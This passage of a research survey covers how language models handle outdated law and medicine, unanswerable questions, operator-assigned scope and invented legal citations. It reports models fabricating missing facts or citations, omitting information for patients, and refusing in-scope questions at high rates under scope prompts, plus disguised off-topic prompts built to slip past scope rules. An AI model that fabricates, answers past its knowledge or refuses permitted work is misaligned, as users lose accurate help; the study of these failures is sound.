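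A model with a recent training cutoff can still handle recent material badly. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of how well models check citations, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash did much worse on recent papers than a Google Pro model with a comparable cutoff. The paper attributes the difference to post-training.

### Misjudging the current date

A model has no clock, so unless someone supplies the date, it has to infer it from its training. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking models for the year directly and by giving them phrases such as "In 2019 there" to see whether they continued with a past-tense verb such as "was" or with "is" or "will". The study defined a model's implicit present as the first year for which the past tense was less likely than the alternative.

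For 13 models that had only been pretrained, this implicit present was on average within about ten months of the training cutoff. Direct questions worked much less well at that stage. OLMo 2, an open model whose data ran to December 2023, gave answers that averaged between 2011 and 2016, depending on its size and stage of training. Its training text mentioned 2008 or 2010 most often. Post-training then moved its answer to 2023.

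Stating a different year in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) changed the model's direct answer about the current year in 94.6% of cases, but changed the implicit present, the time its writing treats as now, in only 1.7%. A model that has just stated the correct year may therefore still write about the previous year as if it were in the future.

The experiments used fairly small, older models, and van Adrichem and colleagues did not test whether implicitly assuming the wrong current date leads models to give outdated advice. Even a model that handled the date perfectly could use it only to estimate how much it might have missed.

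### Superseded law

A small amendment to German tenancy law can make a model's answer outdated. Until the end of 2024, a tenant who objected to a landlord's notice on grounds of hardship had to sign the objection by hand. Since 1 January 2025 an email is enough, so a model relying on the old rule could wrongly tell a tenant given notice in February 2025 that an emailed objection is invalid.

This is one of 115 questions that Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, put to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The questions covered six German statutes, including the income tax act and the criminal procedure code, and all depended on amendments made after November 2024, by which time both models' training data had ended. A language model drafted the questions, and a lawyer and two senior law students checked them. Another model graded the answers, and its grades agreed well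 with a legal expert's on a sample.

Without sources, GPT-5.1 reached the right outcome in 40% of cases and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 24%. Neither got full marks for its legal reasoning on any question. Many of the questions were effectively yes or no, and random guessing would probably have done better than both models on those. Prior and colleagues designed the questions so that the old law leads to the wrong result, so we would expect a model that knows and applies the old law to do worse than chance.

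The models were prompted to rely only on supplied legal texts and to decline if the information was insufficient. In this condition no texts were supplied, so declining every question would have been reasonable. Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 questions and GPT-5.1 declined none.

Web search raised GPT-5.1's share of correct outcomes only to 47% and Claude's to 63%. Supplying the statutes in the version valid on the relevant date raised both to between 83% and 87%. Matching the date matters because the right law, like the right library version, depends on the case and isn't always the newest. Prior and colleagues also asked about a blood test that a police officer ordered in March 2017, five months before an amendment let police order such tests without a judge. Applying today's law to that case gives the wrong answer.

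### Superseded medical advice

Medical guidelines can change just as abruptly. According to *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026), the European Association of Urology's 2024 guideline recommended considering the cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan. The 2025 edition removed the recommendation after the drug lost its American approval for urothelial cancer. A model trained mostly on earlier text can still recommend the drug and cite evidence that was valid at the time, which makes the mistake harder to spot.

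Guan and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 721 multiple-choice questions about guidelines that had changed. Each question offered the current recommendation, the superseded one, two other plausible recommendations and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the superseded one 15.1%, one of the other two 2.9% and "I don't know" 2.5%. The remaining answers were invalid. When GPT-5 chose a wrong recommendation, it chose the superseded one 84% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing at random among the three wrong recommendations.

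The models could not reliably recall the old guidelines either. When asked what an earlier edition recommended, they were only 25% to 54% as accurate as when asked about the current edition. They had learned many recommendations without learning when each one applied. When Guan and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether it agreed with old and new recommendations as of each year from 2000 to 2026, it switched from one to the other in the right year for only 3.6% of the guidelines tested.

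Whether a model favours the older or newer version seems to depend on the material. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested eight popular models on 512 medical questions whose answers had changed as new evidence appeared, and found that they did better on the older knowledge. Guan and colleagues' questions gave the year of the guideline, and some of the revisions were more than a decade old, so the new advice had had time to spread.

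Giving a model the new guideline removes most of the outdated content but doesn't guarantee a complete answer. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 guideline revisions, giving them the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline each time. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model they tested, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases and gave clinically correct advice in 91.6%, but included every relevant part of the revision in only 77.9%.

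Outdated knowledge probably explains only a minority of these shortfalls. For Qwen3-4B, the small model that Zeng and colleagues studied most closely, 5.9% of answers kept outdated content, while 41.5% were incomplete. The model more often left out a condition or misjudged the strength of the recommendation. Telling it to prioritize the new evidence reduced the outdated answers to 4.3% but did not make its answers noticeably more complete.

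Two clinicians reviewed 300 of the small model's responses and judged 144 incomplete, of which 61 were also clinically wrong.

### Why confidence gives little warning

As with the outdated package in the first example, the training data supports the outdated answer, and a later change in the world, such as an election, doesn't lower the model's confidence in it. Software therefore can't rely on low confidence to identify outdated answers and look them up before anyone relies on them.

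*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models, with cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024, on 3,511 questions about who led a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned a company. For example, when asked who governed Pennsylvania in 2024, Llama 2 named Tom Wolf, whose term had ended after the model's cutoff.

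They compared methods for telling which facts had changed since each model's cutoff, using AUROC, the probability that a method scores a changed fact higher than an unchanged one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Existing methods based on uncertainty, consistency or signs of truthfulness scored between 0.49 and 0.56.

Elbadry and colleagues trained a classifier specifically to detect changed facts from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while answering. The classifier scored between 0.80 and 0.93. The model can't contain news from after its training cutoff, so the classifier must be relying on something else, perhaps how often a post changes hands or how long its holder had already served.

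In a simulation where software could check only 20% of the answers, the classifier caught 63% of the outdated facts. A simpler method based on how often each kind of fact changes caught 49%, and using the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer caught 45%. Random checking would have caught about 20%, so the model's uncertainty was more useful in this setting than the AUROC figures suggest.

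## Questions a model should decline: AbstentionBench and tests of assigned scope

Looking up the latest version or statute prevents many outdated answers, but some questions have no answer to look up, and others are not the assistant's to answer. "Out of scope" can mean three things:

- Nobody can answer the question as asked, because the answer is unknown, the question rests on a mistake or a necessary detail is missing.
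- The answer needs a professional's judgement, or facts about the person's situation that the model doesn't have.
- The operator, meaning the company that deployed the model, gave it a different job.

The developer who asked a coding assistant about selling software without publishing the source code ran into the last two, which need different safeguards. A bank's assistant can name the capital of France with complete and justified confidence, so only the bank's instructions can give it a reason to decline the question.

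### Unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, June 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that mix answerable questions with more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. It sorted the unanswerable questions into six types.

| Type | Example | Why a direct answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown answer | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | Nobody has chosen the host yet |
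| False premise | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? | Mark Twain wrote it |
| Stale | What is the latest season's audience score on a review site? | The score may have changed since training |
| Subjective | Who is the most innovative living inventor? | It depends on the criteria |
| Missing context | A counsellor is advising Betty and James. Which of them wants to study science? | The text doesn't say |
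| Unclear intent | When did "we" last miss the college basketball tournament? | "We" could be any team |

AbstentionBench counted a reply as abstention if the model said it didn't know, asked for the missing detail, corrected the premise or set out several possible answers. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged the replies and matched human labels on 88% of a sample. It was told whether each question should be declined, which may have influenced its verdicts.

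The main score is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Making models bigger hardly improved it. Llama 3.1 scored 66% with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, reached 71%.

Llama 3.1 8B did worst on false premises, at 53%, and best on stale questions, at 95%. The high score on stale questions seems to contradict the finding that models give outdated answers without any sign of doubt, but the wording of the questions probably explains it. The benchmark's stale questions tend to contain words such as "current" or "most recent", which prompt a model to mention its cutoff. A question about a Python library or a tenant's rights usually lacks such words.

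### Reasoning models that answer anyway

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues' best-known finding is that training for this reduced abstention by an average of 24 percentage points (reported as "24%") across two pairs of models. Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 66% of the unanswerable questions, and a reasoning model built from it abstained on 46%. For Qwen 2.5 32B and its reasoning counterpart, the rates were 71% and 43%. The reasoning models abstained about a third less often than the originals, while their accuracy on answerable questions was three to five points higher.

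Other results in the study suggest that the loss depends on how a developer trains the model. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69%. In another family of models, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lowered the score by only one or two points.

In one example of this failure, the researchers took a maths problem about a ladder sliding down a wall and deleted everything except the final question, which asks how fast the top is moving when it is 3 metres up. The reasoning model s1.1 wrote several times that the ladder's length was missing. It then tried lengths of 5 and 6 metres, worked backwards from the four answer options and chose 6√2 metres per second.

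In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (August 2025) examined this pattern in five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They gave the models maths problems that had been made unsolvable, for example by removing a key fact, and told them to reply "I don't know" to any problem that lacked information. The models did so for only 17% to 54% of the problems. In some failures, the model invented the missing fact, and in others it kept reasoning without progress until it reached the 10,000-token limit.

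When the researchers interrupted the circular cases and demanded an answer, the models gave a correct "I don't know" at some point in more than half of them. A simple classifier could also tell solvable from unsolvable problems using the models' internal activations, in most cases with over 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning. The models therefore had the information needed to abstain but often didn't use it. Intervening during the reasoning raised abstention to 61–78%, with little effect on solvable problems.

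Rewarding abstention in training narrows, but does not close, the gap between detecting that a question is incomplete and declining to answer it. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with this reward, and its abstention rate on incomplete questions rose from 21% to 64%. In its reasoning, the model identified the missing information in 78% of cases, so it still answered some questions after writing that they were incomplete.

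### Retests in 2026

A short instruction can recover much of the lost abstention. In *AbstentionOPSD* (November 2026), Li and Gu tested three small Qwen3 models on 744 questions, some from AbstentionBench. Without special instructions, the two larger models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, abstained on 47% and 48% of the unanswerable questions. Adding two sentences that told them to answer if the information given was sufficient and otherwise abstain raised this to 75% and 79%. The smallest model improved less, from about 54% to 70%. False abstention stayed below 1% for all three. Models therefore seem to fail largely because they favour answering by default. But Liu and colleagues' models often failed despite a similar instruction, on problems drawn partly from maths competitions.

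Stronger models are good at declining unanswerable questions about a supplied passage. *SAGE-QA* (2026) used SQuAD 2.0, an AbstentionBench dataset in which some passages don't contain the answer. Frontier models, including Claude and Gemini, answered 8.5% to 11.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 29% to 51% for open models without extra training.

Models look worse on closed-book questions. In October 2026, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues gave eight recent models 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research papers (*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*). Every question included the option to abstain. In a second version, a wrong option replaced the right one, so abstaining was the only correct choice. The table shows four of the models. The figures marked ≈ are calculated from the published scores.

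| Model | Right, when the right option was there | Wrong, same questions | Abstained, same questions | Abstained, right option removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | ≈34% | ≈3% | 63% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | ≈45% | ≈19% | 36% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | ≈56% | ≈38% | 6% | 10% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | ≈58% | ≈42% | 0.2% | 2% |

Removing the right option raised abstention by an average of only five points across the eight models. Sol failed most clearly, almost always choosing a wrong answer when the right one was missing, even though it could identify the right one more than half the time.

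Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention in the original version as a false abstention, which makes Astra look far too cautious. Astra's share of right answers was about 24 points lower than Sol's, but its share of wrong answers was about 39 points lower, so many of its abstentions were on questions it would probably have got wrong. The test is small, a language model wrote the questions, and no Arctic expert checked them. Even so, the difference between Astra and Sol, which come from the same company, is far too large for a few faulty questions to explain.

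### Medical and legal questions

Questions about someone's health or legal position usually have an answer, but finding it may require an examination, a document or a professional's judgement. Chatbots used to warn people about this with a disclaimer. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions. The share of answers stating that the model was not a medical professional, or that its answer could not replace medical advice, fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to 0.97% for the 2025 models.

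Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, which is still common. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, collected 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. They wrote each of 19 cases from the viewpoint of the person affected, a relative and a clinician describing a patient. When the person affected or a relative asked, 95% of answers recommended seeing a professional, but only 14% said that the model was not a doctor or not qualified to advise. This disclaimer appeared in fewer than 2% of answers from 21 of the 41 models, and in 91% of answers from Qwen 3.5 Plus.

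The referral figures may be somewhat high because a language model did the counting. On a sample of 200 answers, it found a referral in 85% and human coders found one in 74%. The human coders also disagreed with each other on nearly a quarter of the sample.

The models also omitted information depending on who seemed to be asking. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug approved in the United States for binge-eating disorder. When asked an open-ended question about what they would recommend, models named it in 92% of answers to clinicians but 18% of answers to patients. When patients asked specifically about medication, models named it in 79% of answers. A patient who doesn't know to ask about drugs may never hear of the standard one, and can't tell from the answer that anything was left out.

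In law, the boundary is more formal. In most American states, anyone may explain the law in general, but only a lawyer may apply it to a particular person's situation. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) turned 65 court cases about unlicensed legal practice into three-step conversations and ran them on 23 models released since 2023. Of the 26,910 responses, 58.4% contained advice reserved for lawyers and 81% referred the user to a lawyer, legal aid or a similar source, so at least 39% did both.

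Newer models gave significantly more legal advice. They also made fewer referrals, but that trend could be due to chance (p = 0.077). Referrals became less common after the first message in a conversation.

A developer's policy may matter a lot here. In its 2023 principles, Anthropic told its models to avoid giving the impression of specific legal advice and to suggest a lawyer instead. In the 2026 version, it compares its model to a friend with a lawyer's knowledge. Claude Fable 5, released after the change, gave reserved advice 35.6 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, released before it. But Haiku is also a much smaller model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the policy.

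Advice that only lawyers are allowed to give can still be good when it comes from a chatbot. Some scholars want to relax the rules for chatbots because many people can't afford a lawyer, and a correct answer could help them more than a referral they can't use. Escher and colleagues therefore asked four lawyers to read ten conversations each. The lawyers found incomplete, misleading and sometimes dangerous advice. Their main concern was the chatbots' failure to ask for essential facts, rather than invented case law. In immigration cases, for instance, some suggested steps could have drawn the authorities' attention to people at risk of deportation.

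This is the same fault as choosing a length for the ladder, with worse consequences. A referral at the end does little to correct it, because the advice before it still rests on guesses about the person's situation. Asking for the missing facts first would address the problem without a refusal.

### Keeping to an assigned job

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models stick to a narrow job. Its system prompts describe 21 assistants, such as a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each prompt sets out the assistant's role, what it can and cannot do, how to resist attempts to override its instructions, and a standard reply to out-of-scope requests, with examples.

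Each assistant then received three kinds of request in English, Chinese and Hindi: 50 in-scope questions per language, 3,351 off-topic exam questions on subjects such as mathematics, and versions of the off-topic questions that a language model had rewritten to look like part of the assistant's job. For example, a scheduling assistant might get an algebra problem worded as a question about appointments.

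Among the best models of 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused at least 95% of both the plain and the disguised off-topic questions in English, while wrongly refusing 0.2% and 5.2% of the in-scope ones, respectively. Smaller and open models did far worse, especially on disguised questions. Answering one disguised question could also make a model refuse less often afterwards. After Phi-4, acting as a human-resources assistant, answered one disguised question, its refusal rate for others fell from 67% to 8%.

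Reasoning had mixed effects on refusals. Lei and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen3 with and without reasoning. With reasoning, five refused fewer of the plain off-topic questions and two refused more. The 30-billion-parameter model refused 24% of the disguised questions without reasoning and 93% with it.

Lei and colleagues also tried two prompting remedies. One asks the model to reduce the user's message to its simplest form before responding, which removes the disguise. The other adds a reminder after the message to disregard the text above and focus on the system prompt. The table shows the effect of the reminder in English.

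| Model | In-scope questions wrongly refused | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised questions refused | Wrongly refused, with reminder | Disguised questions refused, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 1.8% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.4% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 1.7% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 15.4% | 81.9% | 24.0% | 13.8% | 96.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.3% | 98.9% | 37.3% | 43.4% | 93.8% |
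| Gemma 3 27B | 26.3% | 94.2% | 18.2% | 62.9% | 69.3% |

The reminder greatly improved Llama 3.3's results with almost no downside, but it made Flash-Lite refuse nearly half of the questions it was supposed to answer. With the message simplified instead, Flash-Lite wrongly refused 18% of in-scope questions and correctly refused 71% of the disguised out-of-scope questions. The reminder's effect also varied by language. In Hindi, it increased the share of in-scope questions that Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model wrongly refused from 33% to 81%. Operators therefore need to test a prompt on their own model, with their users' questions and languages.

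All these models have newer successors, so the scores are poor evidence about current assistants. How much an off-topic answer matters is also debatable. Lei and colleagues treat it as a sign that the operator has lost control of the model and that more serious rules may fail too, but they don't test whether models that answer off-topic questions also break more serious rules. When a bank's assistant solves an algebra problem, the harm is mostly the bank's wasted money.

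### How operators enforce scope

The system prompt is the easiest way to enforce scope because it needs no extra software. Its weakness is that the same model has to interpret both the operator's rules and a user's attempt to get round them. As the table shows, the share of questions wrongly refused with this method ranges from almost zero to more than a quarter, even before the operator adds a reminder.

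An operator can add a separate topic classifier, usually a small model used only for this task. It scores how likely each message is to be on topic before the message reaches the assistant. If the score is below a threshold, the software sends a standard refusal instead of passing the message on. A higher threshold blocks more off-topic messages but also more on-topic ones.

Because most users ask on-topic questions, even a small rate of wrongful blocking can affect many of them. Suppose an assistant gets 1,000 messages a day, 50 of them off topic. A classifier that blocks 90% of off-topic messages and 2% of on-topic ones will stop 45 off-topic messages and 19 on-topic ones. If only 10 messages are off topic, it will stop 9 of those and about 20 on-topic ones, so most of the messages it blocks will be on topic.

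Short follow-ups such as "And for my wife?" are easy to misjudge, so the classifier should also receive the earlier conversation. It can also check the assistant's reply before the user sees it, which helps catch disguised requests because the solution to an algebra problem still looks like algebra. But each added check can block some legitimate questions that the others let through.

Handing the conversation to a person suits questions that are on topic but need judgement, such as a refund request that the written policy doesn't cover. A topic classifier would let the assistant answer these. The operator can list subjects that always go to staff, let the assistant request a transfer, or send staff the messages whose classifier scores fall in an uncertain middle range. A mistaken transfer takes up staff time and makes the user wait, but the user still gets an answer. When no staff are available,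 such as at night, or the queue is too long, a mistaken transfer has the same effect as wrongly refusing the question.

None of these measures checks whether an on-topic answer is correct. New York City's MyCity chatbot gave business owners wrong legal advice on the subject the city had deployed it to explain.

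## Invented citations and wrong advice: sanctions, liability and data-protection complaints

A court can't punish a language model, so it has to decide which person or organisation had a duty to prevent the error. If a legal brief cites an invented case, that is usually the lawyer who signed the brief. If a company's chatbot gives wrong advice, it may be the company. Responsibility for false statements about people is harder to assign, because the developer never chose the words and often can't correct what the model learned.

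### Mata v. Avianca and the duty to check

In 2023, lawyers for a passenger suing the airline Avianca over an injury used ChatGPT to research a brief. The brief cited at least six court decisions that did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented.

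Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. Castel found that they had acted in bad faith, largely because of what they did after the first challenge.

*Mata v. Avianca* was the first such case to become widely known, but an earlier one had already reached a court. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions, lists an Australian appeal from the previous month in which a man representing himself relied on authorities that did not exist. The judges suspected that a program such as ChatGPT had helped him.

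The lawyers breached a duty that predates language models. Under Rule 11 of the American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. Citing an invented case violates this rule, and citing a real case that a higher court has since overruled can violate it too, so a lawyer who relies on a model's outdated answer may also be in breach.

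The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. How much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task, and managers must set clear policies for their firms.

### How many cases there are

In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, usually fake citations. It also includes a few decisions in which AI use was only alleged. According to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), the total rose from 149 in June 2025 to 690 that December. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a total of 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

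About two-thirds of the cases are American. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database on 12 October, when it held 1,492 American cases. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of these and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' cases rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date.

Other countries have fewer recorded cases, partly because their court documents are harder to get. A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

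None of these totals gives a rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI or how many false citations go unnoticed. Charlotin himself thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

The number of new cases may now be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools.

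But recent quarters are always undercounted, because Charlotin keeps finding older decisions. In May, he told Scientific American (*AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*) that the number had levelled off at 350 to 400 decisions a quarter, and the counts for the first two quarters have since risen well above that. A similar revision would bring the third quarter roughly level with the second. Between 10 October and 23 November the database grew by 150 cases, but it lists only 117 for the whole fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were from earlier quarters.

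Decisions also come long after the mistakes. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a sanction that a Delaware judge imposed in November 2026 over a brief from the year before. Even a real fall in the number of decisions would therefore reflect the models and habits of some months earlier.

### Sanctions

Most penalties are small. Vaquill found a dollar amount in 158 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers, and the median was $3,000. The database records a professional sanction in 116 cases. Many of the other entries are warnings or orders to explain.

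How a lawyer responds to being caught can matter more than the original error, as several of the best-known cases show.

| Case | Conduct that counted against the lawyers | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| *People v. Crabill*, Colorado, November 2023 | Noticed the problem before a hearing, did not tell the court and falsely blamed an intern | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served and the rest on probation |
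| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon, December 2025 and March 2026 | Deleted the fake cases but left in the statements of law that relied on them | $110,204, the largest American sum in the database |
| *Fletcher v. Experian*, Fifth Circuit, February 2026 | Was not forthcoming and did not accept responsibility | $2,500 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit, June 2026 | Did not disclose the use of AI when correcting the brief | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from practice before the court |

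In *Fletcher* and *Lnu*, the judges wrote that candour would probably, or might, have earned a lighter penalty.

The largest sums come from paying the other side's legal fees. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, opposing lawyers have realised they can claim for time spent contesting a brief with fake citations. An Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations. In Canada, a lawyer had to pay C$31,150 towards the Law Society of Ontario's costs. An expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) called this the highest such figure in the country.

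Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts removed a California lawyer from a case after three filings with fictitious citations and imposed costs of up to $10,000.

Responsibility can extend beyond the person who used the tool. In the Delaware case, the judge found that three lawyers, including the local counsel, had broken professional conduct rules. The judge fined the other two $3,000 but did not fine the local counsel, who had accepted responsibility despite receiving the brief at the last minute.

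People who represent themselves have no law licence at risk, but a court can dismiss their case. In June 2023 a court in Maine dismissed one litigant's complaint and ordered them to pay legal fees. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, points out that many people who represent themselves can't afford a lawyer and depend on free or cheap AI tools. A fine seems a poor remedy for them, although their opponents still have to spend time and money looking for cases that don't exist.

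Some courts have added their own rules. Florida now requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that their citations are accurate, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The Fifth Circuit considered requiring a certificate about AI use but decided against it. Since lawyers already have to check their citations, a certificate is mainly a reminder, and reminders have not worked well so far. Scientific American describes an Alabama lawyer who promised not to cite non-existent cases again, then cited more of them in the next sentence.

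### Consultants and researchers

Outside court, there may be no opponent looking for mistakes. Deloitte's Australian firm wrote a report for the federal employment department on the system that automatically penalises people on welfare. The contract was worth about A$440,000. After the report came out in 2025, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

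The department published a corrected version in October, which disclosed that the authors had used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte maintained that the findings and recommendations still stood, but repaid part of the fee. The firm owed its duty to the department as its client, and the refund settled matters only between the two of them, because welfare recipients affected by the system had no contract with Deloitte.

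In June 2026, after the Deloitte affair, *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* (Hale, 2026) reported similar problems in a KPMG publication about AI. It cited GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text.

Invented references are far more common in scientific papers than in court filings, and researchers seldom face consequences for them. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references in papers from 2025 alone were hallucinated. A separate audit of biomedical papers found 4,406 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of those papers by February.

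That may be changing. The preprint site arXiv now bans authors for a year if their papers show clear signs of unchecked AI output, such as invented references, as the librarian Aaron Tay explains.

### If new models rarely invent references, why do cases continue?

The 2023 evidence on invented references no longer describes the best models. That year, William Walters and Esther Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited were fake. In November 2026, Queen and Zou of Stanford repeated the test in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, which rechecks 50 well-known claims about language models on 20 newer models. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a citation, though some other models still did.

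Queen and Zou classify the 2023 finding as "expired", meaning that the fitted trend across models has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. A fifth of 55% is 11%, so the finding could count as expired while as many as 11% of references were still fake. The leading models do much better than that. Turner (2026), in a commentary also titled *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes them as "at or approaching zero".

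Another study from this autumn seems to contradict this. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a passage from a biomedical paper with one reference removed and asked them to supply it without web search. The five models released in 2026 invented the reference in 35.3% of their responses. Only 31.8% named a real paper with the correct identifier, journal, year and authors.

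Claude Opus 4.8 invented references least often, in 10.2% of all responses, but it declined 52.1% of the requests. It invented 21.3% of the references it supplied.

Part of the difference may come from the models, since the newest one Topaz and colleagues tested dates from May 2026. The tasks also differ. A model writing a literature review can choose works it knows well, whereas Topaz and colleagues asked for a reference to fit a particular gap in a passage. In 50 of their 69 passages, the original reference was fabricated, so the model had no real one to recall.

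A lawyer often needs a case that supports a specific argument. If the argument is weak, no such case may exist, and the correct answer is then that the model can't find one. A low rate of invented citations in literature reviews is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low in legal briefs.

Even a low rate of invented citations adds up over a long document. Suppose a model invents 1% of its citations and a brief contains 30 citations. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one citation is invented is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%.

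Many litigants also don't use the newest models, and the database rarely records which ones they used. Among the 587 American cases involving lawyers, Vaquill found a named tool in only 117. About half of those were ChatGPT or another GPT model, usually with no way to tell the version. Some were products sold specifically to lawyers, which search legal databases but still make mistakes.

The errors are also changing. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites the Fifth Circuit's observation that the problem now often involves false quotations or misstatements of law. For example, a brief can cite a real case but attribute to it a sentence the judges never wrote. Checking only that the case exists would not catch this, so misleading briefs could remain common even if invented cases become rare.

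The remaining explanation is that people don't check. Researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths, then gave them both kinds of task. According to Scientific American, the warning made students check the summaries more often but had no significant effect on how often they checked the maths. Some trusted the tool anyway, and some were short of time. In experiments at the Wharton School, people relied less on faulty AI output when they received feedback on each answer and cash for correct ones, but they did not stop relying on it.

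Checking also takes up time that the tool was supposed to save. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) cites research on service workers in which the main reason for not validating AI output was that nobody was paying attention to the errors. If so, better models could make the remaining errors harder to catch, because each correct answer makes the next check feel less necessary. In court, at least, the opposing side has a reason to look for errors, especially if it might recover fees.

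### Air Canada's chatbot

Companies that deploy chatbots have a different duty because customers, rather than professionals, rely on the answers. The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a customer could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduced fare after flying. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel, and pointed out that the chatbot's answer had linked to the page with the correct policy.

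The tribunal treated the chatbot's answer as negligent misrepresentation. A claimant must show that the company owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the claimant reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty because Moffatt was its customer. It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt would not have paid full price for a last-minute flight without the chatbot's answer.

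Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He found that the company was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. In February 2024 the tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88, plus interest and fees.

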